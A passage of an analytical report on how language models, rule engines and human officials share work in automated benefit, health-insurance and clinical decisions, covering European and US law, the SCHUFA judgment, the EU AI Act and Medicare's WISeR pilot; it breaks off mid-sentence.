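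One way is to change what officials see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that a model was unsure about. Showing them the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a benefits office, the official would see the payslip, the payroll record and the relevant rule, but not a recommendation to refuse. This matters most for the cases that a system refers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's answers to low-confidence questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

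Correcting a mistake should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. If an official can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, more wrong refusals will stand.

Finally, the agency can measure how well its officials review cases by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the queue. If officials catch 30 of 50 planted wrong refusals, a review prevents about 60% of the harm, and the threshold for referring a refusal is 40 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or 3.3%. The agency would also need to plant correct refusals, because an official who overturned every refusal would catch all 50.

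## When does the law treat the model's output as the decision?

An agency can't rely on cost alone to choose which cases an official sees, because many countries limit what a machine may decide without a person. To apply those limits, a court has to work out who or what made the decision. For the food allowance, the engine issues the binding decision and the model only supplies facts, but a court may look beyond these formal roles to what actually determined the outcome.

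### Finland: rules that people wrote in advance

Finnish law comes close to requiring a rule engine. The Administrative Procedure Act has had a chapter on automatic decisions since 1 May 2023. The amending act, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), defines a decision as automatic if it closes a case without a natural person checking and approving it. Section 53e allows automatic decisions in two situations: when nothing in the case needs case-by-case consideration, or when an official has already assessed the parts that do. In both situations, the decision must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand from the law.

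The second situation fits the case of the mother with the lodger. An official decides whether the lodger belongs to the household, the rule engine applies the limit, and nobody has to sign the result.

Section 53f adds that the person must be able to demand a free review by the authority, and section 53e bars a machine from deciding that review. That right isn't a precondition for automation when the decision grants what the applicant asked for and no other party is involved, so Finland already makes approvals easier to automate than refusals.

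KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) shows how an authority applies these rules. The KEHA Centre provides administrative services to Finland's employment offices. On 14 October 2024, it decided to automate the statements those offices issue when someone starts or ends a job search. An unemployment fund or Kela, the national benefits agency, relies on the statement when deciding whether to pay.

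The KEHA Centre, citing the government's bill, describes processing rules as "drawn up in advance by a natural person". These rules set which variables matter, how the system reaches a result, when an official must step in and which cases leave automated processing. A case can go to an official if a jobseeker's declaration doesn't match other records, and it does go to one if the jobseeker makes a statement when invited to comment. For at least five years after closing a case, the KEHA Centre must be able to show which rules it applied and where an official took part.

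The rules can involve interpretation. According to the bill, an authority may also automate a type of case that the law leaves open if its settled practice is to decide all such cases the same way. A settled practice of counting lodgers who share the main meal five days a week might qualify. But the KEHA Centre uses only rule-based logic to make decisions and expressly excludes probabilistic reasoning, which it equates with AI that learns.

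### Could a model fill the fact record in Finland?

Under the KEHA Centre's current decision, the law almost certainly does not treat a model's output as the decision. The rules send the text that a model would be most useful for reading, such as a jobseeker's own account of events, to an official.

Another authority could try to write a decision that allows extraction. The argument for this is that section 53e requires the *outcome* to follow from processing rules, and a model that copies 620 dollars from a payslip doesn't change those rules. The authority could also write a rule to trust the copy only if payroll data gives the same outcome. But the bill's definition also covers the processing of a case, and nobody writes rules in advance for how a model will read a smudged digit. Section 53e doesn't mention extraction, so either reading is possible. The case for allowing extraction is strongest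 for typed amounts that the agency can check against another source.

The argument fails when a field calls for judgement. If a model fills in whether the lodger belongs to the household, no official has considered a question that needs individual consideration, and running a rule engine after the model doesn't change that.

The easiest way to keep a model's output from counting as the decision is to have an official approve it. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that when its system drafts a decision and an officer verifies and finalises the draft, Finnish law doesn't regard this as automated decision-making. Other authorities automate decisions without needing a model. The Legal Register Centre's *Decisions on the use of automation* lists conditions for automatically deciding a request for more time to pay, such as that the applicant has complied with earlier payment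 decisions and sent only one application that day. The agency should be able to check both in its own records. If any condition fails, an employee takes over.

### Germany: no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automatic decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). *Ermessen* is discretion over the outcome, such as whether to accept a late form. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room for judgement in applying a term, within which courts largely defer to the authority.

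That wording rules out less automation than it seems to. German courts normally review an authority's reading of a vague term in full, so most vague terms carry no margin of judgement. If "household" is one of them, section 35a doesn't by itself stop a machine from applying it, although the agency would still need a provision that permits automation. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets public broadcasters issue licence-fee notices automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of judgement.

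Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits, which focus on whether an official has any reason to look at a case. A taxpayer can create that reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. The benefits code also requires an authority to consider relevant facts that its automatic procedure would miss, and a bill from the Landtag of Baden-Württemberg contains the same duty. In the case of the family whose only earner died on the 12th of the month, if the widow explains that the wages have stopped, the authority would have to consider this even if the fact record has no field for it. A model that reads her letter and alerts an official would help the agency meet this duty without deciding anything.

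### France: no algorithm that rewrites its own rules

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It stressed that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance. It also set conditions. The decision must disclose that an algorithm produced it, an authority hearing an administrative appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone, and the algorithm can't process sensitive data such as health records. If a protected secret prevents the authority from revealing how the algorithm works, it can't base a decision on the algorithm alone.

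The Council also required an authority to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case. It concluded that no authority may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and approval.

Read literally, that ban doesn't usually cover a language model, because the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. If the supplier updated the model without notice, the Council's concern about control would also apply, since the authority would be using changes it had never approved. Running a fixed copy would address that concern but wouldn't make the model's answers easier to explain.

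### Austria and Bavaria go the other way

Newer laws restrict automated decisions less. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that the lower house of Austria's parliament voted on 23 September 2026 to allow fully automatic decisions, where previously a person had to approve each one. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the new section 18a covers both rule-based systems and AI, and that a ministry or authority can specify by regulation which types of case qualify. A case that involves discretion can still qualify, for example if the authority has settled in advance how to exercise it.

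Section 18a instead requires the authority to keep a "determining influence" over the process. At a minimum, the system must be traceable, the authority must test it and document the tests before use, checks must continue once it is in use, and staff must be able to stop a case and take it over. According to the official notes to the bill, a system that keeps learning in use will usually be ruled out. Anyone who receives an automatic decision can object within two weeks without giving a reason. The decision then lapses, and a person must make a new one. This protection doesn't cover automated penalty orders.

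The rights group epicenter.works accepts full automation for low-risk, rule-based mass procedures but complains that the bill doesn't adequately consider how differently language models work. The complaint is fair as a reading of the law's text, which doesn't distinguish between language models and rule engines. The traceability requirement may still separate them in practice. A rule engine meets it by producing a trace, while an authority that used a model to apply the rules would have to find another way to show how each decision was reached.

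Bavaria has gone further. Its state parliament passed a law that lets authorities use AI for discretionary decisions, in principle in every kind of administrative procedure, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. The state government suggested starting with grants, market permits and simple building permits. Johannes Becher, a Green politician, called the law a "blank cheque for AI". Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, replied that people are fallible too and that courts also overturn their decisions. That is true, but a court reviewing a discretionary decision examines which considerations the authority weighed. The court can ask an official about them, but a list of considerations produced by a model may not be what led to its answer.

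### The opposite risk: a preparatory score that counts as a decision

These national rules must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The article does not distinguish between models and rule engines, so an agency that decided the food allowance with a rule engine alone would still need an authorising law. The KEHA Centre relies on the Finnish provisions for that authorisation.

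An agency cannot always avoid Article 22 by calling the model's output preparation and leaving the final decision to someone else. The EU Court of Justice rejected one version of that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but wouldn't reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

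The court said Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The court concluded that the score was itself an automated decision because the bank "draws strongly" on it.

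The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have no right to learn the logic of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain that logic because it generally didn't know it.

### Does the judgment reach a model that only supplies facts?

The Court of Justice has not ruled on a model that feeds a rule engine, so it is unsettled whether the SCHUFA judgment extends to one. Many systems do not raise this question. If an agency runs both the model and the engine and no official takes part, the whole process is one automated decision, and Article 22 applies whichever component determined the outcome. The judgment matters when a person or a separate organisation uses the model's output to reach the decision.

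The argument is weakest on whether an extracted fact is a "decision" at all. SCHUFA evaluated OQ by predicting her behaviour, whereas a model that copies 620 dollars from a payslip predicts nothing. But the court defined a decision largely by its effects, and if the model misread the figure as 626, the family would lose its allowance. The judgment fits much better when the model answers an open-textured question. "The lodger does not belong to the household" is an assessment of how particular people live, and the finding in Machina Pauliana that a debtor knew creditors would lose out is also an assessment of a particular party.

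The requirement that processing be solely automated is easier to satisfy. The model needn't be profiling anyone, because Article 22 covers all automated processing, "including profiling". Extraction is automatic unless someone checks it. If an official compares the payslip with the extracted figure before the engine runs, the requirement probably isn't met.

A rule engine relies on the model's output more than a bank relies on a score, because the engine has to use its inputs, while a loan officer can ignore the score. Even so, a value the engine has to use isn't always decisive, since a small misreading changes the result only near the limit. For the mother with the lodger, the answer about him determines the outcome. The 2,700-dollar limit determines it just as much, but the legislature chose and published that limit, and it applies to everyone. The answer about the lodger is the only contested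 point that is specific to her.

The gap in protection depends on who controls the model. If a supplier reads payslips only on the agency's instructions, the agency remains responsible under the GDPR and must obtain any information the mother is entitled to, so there is little or no gap. If an independent income-checking company produces a figure with its own model and sells it to agencies, its position is close to SCHUFA's.

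| Who reads the documents | What happens next | Likely position under Article 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency's model | The engine issues the decision | The whole process is an automated decision |
| The agency's model | An official checks the evidence and can change the result | Probably outside Article 22 |
| The agency's model | An official approves nearly everything without checking | Arguably an automated decision |
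| An independent company's model | The agency relies on the company's findings | Arguably the company's output is itself a decision, especially if it involves judgement |

Most agencies should worry about the third row in particular. Under Finnish procedural law, an officer's approval exempts a draft from the rules on automation, but after the SCHUFA judgment it may not exempt the draft from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. How often officials agree with the model isn't a reliable test of whether a person is deciding, because a careful official would nearly always agree with a very accurate model. Planting errors in the model's drafts is a better test, because an agency whose officials catch most of them can show that a person is deciding.

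The KEHA Centre has in effect accepted a version of this argument. It treats each of its automatic statements as a decision that must meet the requirements of Article 22, although the statements are preparatory. Kela or a fund decides on payment, and the jobseeker can't appeal against the statement itself.

A system that falls under Article 22 can still be lawful, but it has extra duties. The authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The CJEU also requires measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. For a system like the food allowance, that would mean checking the extraction as well as the rules. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits, so a disability benefit needs more legal support than one based on income.

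### What the person can ask to have explained

The GDPR also entitles someone subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two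 sides' interests.

A rule engine makes part of this easy. Suppose it refuses a family of three that earns 630 dollars a week. The agency can rerun the case with lower pay and tell the family that they would have qualified at 623 dollars. Sending them the raw trace might not satisfy the court, because a trace with hundreds of entries is the sort of step-by-step description the court rejected.

The explanation would also have to cover the model's part. Source pointers do this for a wage, and for the lodger question the agency can report how a different answer would have changed the outcome. It is harder to explain why the model answered as it did, because the court asked for the principles "actually applied" and the model's written reasons may not match them. An agency that can't explain the model's answer about the lodger should have an official answer the question instead.

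### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use, whether or not they use personal data. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which includes language models. According to its preamble, it should not cover automated systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A decision table that officials wrote by hand therefore falls outside it.

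It is less clear whether other rule engines count as AI. Under the same passage of the preamble, AI includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which might cover a Prolog program searching for a proof. Rules that a model drafted also weren't defined *solely* by people. An agency could argue that its lawyers adopted each rule as their own by checking it, but it is unclear from the wording whether that is enough. Having a model write the engine, the cheapest way to build one, could therefore bring it under an Act that wouldn't otherwise apply.

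The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy standards. High-risk uses include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not ordinary tax assessment.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption can cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. The preamble's first example of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what extraction does. A supplier of a payslip reader therefore has a good argument for exemption, and must document it.

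The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A model that decides whether a lodger belongs to the household does more than a narrow procedural task, even if its output is a single yes/no field. If one supplier sells the model and engine together as a tool for deciding eligibility, a regulator could treat the package as one high-risk system. Misreading a wage by 6 dollars can reverse an outcome, so extraction can materially influence decisions even though the preamble treats it as procedural. An exempt payslip reader can still be part of an automated decision under the GDPR, because the two laws apply separately.

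The duties for high-risk uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. As Cornelißen notes, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applied. The new rule generally permits them, provided the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter approach still applies to decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive categories. A British version of the food allowance could therefore be automated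 more freely than a disability benefit.

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling led to the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. An official's approval would probably not count if they approve every refusal without reading it. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit, but they can take it into account.

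The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a decision that would otherwise fall to the minister, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Parliament passed that rule when government computers ran code that people had written. The rule doesn't require the responsible official to be able to explain what the computer did.

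## How has the work been divided in health insurance claims?

In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions about whose medical treatment insurance will cover, and some of them earn more when they refuse. A doctor requests prior authorisation before treatment to find out whether the insurer will pay. After treatment, the doctor or hospital submits a claim for payment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, explains that the two processes involve similar decisions and appeal rights.

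### From request to payment

Suppose a doctor wants to perform a lumbar fusion, an operation that joins bones in the lower back, on a patient with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. The doctor sends the insurer the patient's details, codes for the operation and the diagnosis, and the clinical notes. The insurer must then answer several questions.

| Question | What answering it takes |
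| --- | --- |
| Is the patient enrolled? | A look-up |
| Are the codes valid, and does this operation need authorisation? | A look-up |
| Does the policy accept this diagnosis for this operation? | A look-up |
| Is the amount of treatment within the limit? | Arithmetic |
| Has the patient tried 12 weeks of non-surgical treatment? | Arithmetic, once someone has found the dates in the notes and decided what counts as treatment |
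| Does the scan confirm the diagnosis? | Reading a radiologist's report |
| Is the operation medically necessary for this patient? | Clinical judgement |

A rule engine can answer the first four questions from typed fields. A model could find the treatment dates and read the scan report, with the same extraction risks as for payslips. "Medically necessary" is an open-textured term, and insurers narrow it with criteria such as the 12 weeks. But a patient who is losing feeling in her legs may need the operation sooner, so someone must be able to look beyond the criteria.

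If the insurer approves the request, the hospital operates and sends a claim with the authorisation's reference number. Software can match the claim to the authorisation and calculate the payment, which is mostly mechanical work.

Insurers have long used decision trees to approve treatment. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% said they used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation. AI and machine learning include much more than language models.

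### Turning coverage policies into rules

Insurers publish their coverage policies as prose, so someone has to turn them into rules before an engine can apply them. *From Unstructured Policy to Computable Coverage* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the rules from the policy, people check any rule that gets a low confidence score, and an engine applies the rules to the patient's facts. To get approval, a patient must meet every inclusion criterion for the diagnosis. The engine refuses coverage if any exclusion applies, such as an active infection. If the patient doesn't meet the inclusion criteria or a required fact is missing, the engine returns "pending review".

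Yu tested the engine on a lumbar fusion policy and six invented patients. It approved one, refused two and left three for review, as expected. But Yu wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the test shows only that the engine follows its rules. The test didn't include any real insurer's decisions.

The engine may also mishandle missing evidence. In one published trace, it refused a patient because of an infection and listed severe osteoporosis as an exclusion that "did not match (facts insufficient)". If it treats missing facts the same way when there is no infection, it could repeat the British Nationality Act program's mistake and approve the operation without anyone having checked the patient's bones.

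In the extraction test, a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, extracted all ten criteria from one mock policy in each of three runs. With an earlier prompt, it had split the policy into 5 to 16 rules instead of two, and in one set-up it missed all five exclusions. During development, Yu also saw "6 months" changed to "6 weeks" and "not indicated for" treated as a reason to approve.

Yu argues that a better model wouldn't solve the whole problem, because insurers keep words such as "reasonable" vague partly to preserve their discretion, and a model can't extract a rule that the insurer never wrote. Yu's software is meant to flag vague terms instead, and it caught two of the three that Yu planted in a test policy. The insurer would then have to decide what the flagged terms meant, and patients would have something definite to dispute.

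Encoding the rules can also save money, since an insurer that asks a model to interpret the policy for every request pays for similar work thousands of times. At the AAAI conference in January 2026, researchers presented a system that retrieves the relevant policy language and encodes it as facts and rules. It cut the cost of running the model by 44% and raised the F1 score by 4.5%. F1 combines two kinds of error, so it can rise even if wrongful refusals don't fall. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to insurance contracts, using logic programs to answer questions about coverage.

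### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Doctors have rarely needed advance permission to provide treatment under its traditional form, Original Medicare. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. In each state, a technology company reviews the requests for advance permission.

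GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, describes two ways a treatment can be reviewed. A doctor can ask the company for authorisation, either directly or through the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. In both cases the regional contractor formally approves or denies the claim but must follow the company's decision. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

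According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, if the company refuses the main procedure, Medicare also automatically denies the claims for associated services, without reviewing them separately.

It is harder to tell who or what makes the determination inside the company. CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, and wants the companies to approve requests automatically "wherever possible". On paper, then, the software can approve requests on its own but not refuse them. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* instead describes algorithms that determine medical necessity. Both accounts can be true if the software recommends a refusal and the clinician usually agrees.

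The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and says little is known about how the algorithms work. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports that EFF also questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. CMS's rules make a clinician responsible for each refusal, but the published accounts don't show whether the clinician's judgement, a model or a coded rule decided it. Approvals may be made without any human involvement.

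In Ohio, requests may not have been assessed at first either. According to records that EFF published in September 2026, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

### Refusals, appeals and delays

The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, the contractor in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* (Madley and Wolf, 2026) puts the approval rate of one Washington contractor at 47% up to 30 March. Madley and Wolf write for an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot.

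The American Academy of Sleep Medicine cites a Washington Post analysis, used in EFF's lawsuit, which found that the Texas contractor approved 62% of requests initially and 84% after human review. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, was 92%. WISeR's lower rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused.

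The rise in approvals from 62% to 84% is more informative. Of the requests not approved at first, 58% (22 of every 38) were approved later. If "human review" means that clinicians checked what the software had declined to approve, they disagreed with it more often than not. That would be good evidence that the clinicians were exercising judgement, and a strong reason not to let the software refuse anyone. But if doctors had resubmitted requests with better documents, the rise would reflect the paperwork more than the software.

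Appeal figures would help show how many refusals were wrong. In a June 2026 letter, lawmakers asked CMS for the appeal rate and the share of refusals overturned (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes their complaint that CMS had not released comprehensive data, and no appeal rate for WISeR seems to have come out since. The lawmakers also cited a 2018 federal report on Medicare Advantage, in which 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals was probably lower.

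Many patients have faced delays rather than refusals. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request went 83 days without a response. In October, Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026) published a second batch of records, including CMS's letters to four of the six companies. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told Zyter, the Arizona contractor, that it had sent no letters. CMS also questioned Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later made Virtix submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines.

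Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. However, having a clinician review every refusal doesn't help patients whose requests go unanswered, and a survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that they had previously completed in about two.

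These delays would matter more if CMS expanded the pilot. A June 2025 planning document, which EFF also obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and drugs without published coverage criteria as possible additions. Without published criteria, a patient couldn't check whether the company had applied the right rule.

### When the reviewer gains from refusing

CMS pays each WISeR company a share of the money that the company's reviews save Medicare. It reimburses the regional contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, whatever the outcome.

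Suppose a company's share is 10%, each service costs Medicare 5,000 dollars, and a clinician's review costs the company 40 dollars. A correct refusal earns the company 500 − 40 = 460 dollars. CMS withholds or takes back the payment when an appeal succeeds, so if one in ten wrongful refusals is overturned, a wrongful refusal earns an average of 450 − 40 = 410 dollars. On these payments alone, the company would profit from refusing a patient who almost certainly qualifies, while an agency that counted the harm to the patient would approve the request.

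CMS replies that other parts of the payment system discourage wrongful refusals. Auditors check whether determinations follow Medicare's criteria, and poor results lower the company's quality score and its pay. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Each resubmission is at the company's expense, and the company gets paid only once per patient. CMS can also remove a company that is often wrong.

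EFF found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company is paid $500 for each refusal that isn't overturned, and it makes 1,000 correct refusals and 200 wrongful ones, of which 20 are overturned. It earns 1,180 × $500 = $590,000, or $531,000 after a 10% cut. With only the correct refusals and no cut, it would have earned $500,000. After paying $40 for each of the 200 extra reviews, it is still $23,000 better off. Resubmissions could wipe out that profit, and removal from the pilot would cost the company far more, so the deterrent depends heavily on whether CMS is willing to remove a company.

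A stronger penalty would grow with the number of errors. If auditors check a random 5% of refusals, each wrongful refusal they find represents about 20, so CMS could deduct 20 payments for it. That would remove the profit from wrongful refusals, although it wouldn't compensate the patients. CMS could instead pay companies for each review, as it pays the regional contractors, but then they would have no financial reason to look for waste.

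Doctors have financial incentives too. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) is highly critical of WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying for each service encourages doctors to order too many. KFF adds that providers can use AI to choose billing codes that pay more. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), federal officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. CMS also argues that prior authorisation protects patients from the pain, bleeding and infection that unnecessary procedures can cause.

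Private insurers have a similar interest in refusing claims, since they keep the money they don't pay out. They argue that automation makes reviews faster and that doctors still handle the difficult cases. In 2025, many of them pledged to have medical professionals review all clinical refusals and set a goal of answering most requests in real time by 2027. The pledge is voluntary, and insurers that answer quickly can still refuse too often.

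A simple rule can sometimes save more money than reviewing individual cases. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* explains that spending on skin substitutes grew largely because their prices rose, which prior authorisation doesn't affect. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced standard nationwide payment rates for skin substitutes, which require no judgement about individual patients. CMS expects the new rates to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026.

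### Legal limits on automated refusals

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR for health insurance. The rules depend on the type of cover.

| Type of cover | Rule on refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Employer plans that pay claims from their own funds | Federal law requires a "full and fair" review but has no specific rule on AI |
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity, and software can't decide necessity without considering the individual's circumstances |
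| Medicaid plans run by private companies | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must make the decision |
| Insurance that states regulate | Depends on the state |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician must make the decision, under the pilot's own terms |

By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Illinois lets only a "clinical peer" refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before an insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

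These laws leave out many patients and many refusals. Most workers with insurance through their employer are in plans that pay claims from their own funds, and KFF expects federal law to override state AI rules for those plans. Nearly all the state laws also concern medical necessity, so an insurer may still be able to refuse a claim automatically because the policy excludes the treatment. This roughly matches the division between mechanical checks and judgement in the lumbar fusion example. But if a model mistakenly extracts the code for an excluded procedure, the engine will refuse the claim, and a law about medical necessity may not require anyone to look at it.

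Requirements for human review also have to apply to systems without AI, because an insurer could comply with a ban on AI refusals and still use a simple rule engine to refuse claims without individual review. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly refused claims in bulk without assessing each one. The administrator, whose automation didn't necessarily involve AI, settled by funding compensation for patients. Ziegler (2026) quotes a class action that accuses Cigna, a large insurer, of automatically denying patients an individual review by a physician.

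The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge some of them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override a state law by itself. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare as of May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

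In May, GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice announcing the pilot was only guidance and that the pilot was voluntary, but GAO pointed out that doctors in the six states can't opt out of review. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, and in July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running until at least 11 December 2026.

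## How has the work been divided in clinical care?

Rule engines have helped clinicians decide which treatments patients should have for decades. Language models are now used for this too, especially in prescribing, which involves both free text and rules that a computer can check. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that medication errors cost about 42 billion dollars a year worldwide.

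### Rules that warn a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. A dose-limit check is one of the simplest examples. Suppose a hospital sets a limit of 4,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day for adults, and a doctor orders two 500-milligram tablets every four hours. The rule engine calculates 2 × 500 × 6 = 6,000 milligrams and shows a warning.

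An interaction check looks up pairs of drugs in a table. If a patient takes ten drugs and the doctor adds another, the rule engine checks ten new pairs. Other rules compare an order with the patient's record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A computable guideline links many such rules into a whole course of treatment. The hospital program Glucommander uses fixed rules to calculate insulin doses from a patient's blood glucose, age, weight and height, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics' summary of an FDA filing. A clinician reviews each dose.

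These systems are well known for warning too often. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An engine may warn about two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years, because that history is in the doctor's notes and not in any field the engine reads. If a doctor sees 50 alerts a day, only one of which matters, and dismisses 90% of them unread, she will probably miss the one that matters.

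A model could read a patient's notes and judge which alerts apply, but it might hide an important one. A hospital would do better to show every severe alert and let the model rank only the rest.

A clinician can be right to override an alert. She may depart from a guideline if she has good reasons, whereas a tax officer can't waive a limit because a case is unusual. Guidelines describe what works for most patients, and the trials behind them may have excluded people like her patient. A dying patient may need a dose of painkiller that would be dangerous for someone else. The rule engine's output is therefore usually advice, and the clinician's prescription is the binding decision. This makes the engine harder to evaluate, since a disagreement may be the engine's error, the clinician's error or neither.

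### MEDIC: a model extracts and rules assemble

When a prescription reaches Amazon Pharmacy, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in a standard form and a pharmacist checks them. A slip can be fatal. Patients on methotrexate capsules may need to take them once a week, and taking them daily can kill. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, which drafts the directions for the technician in three stages:

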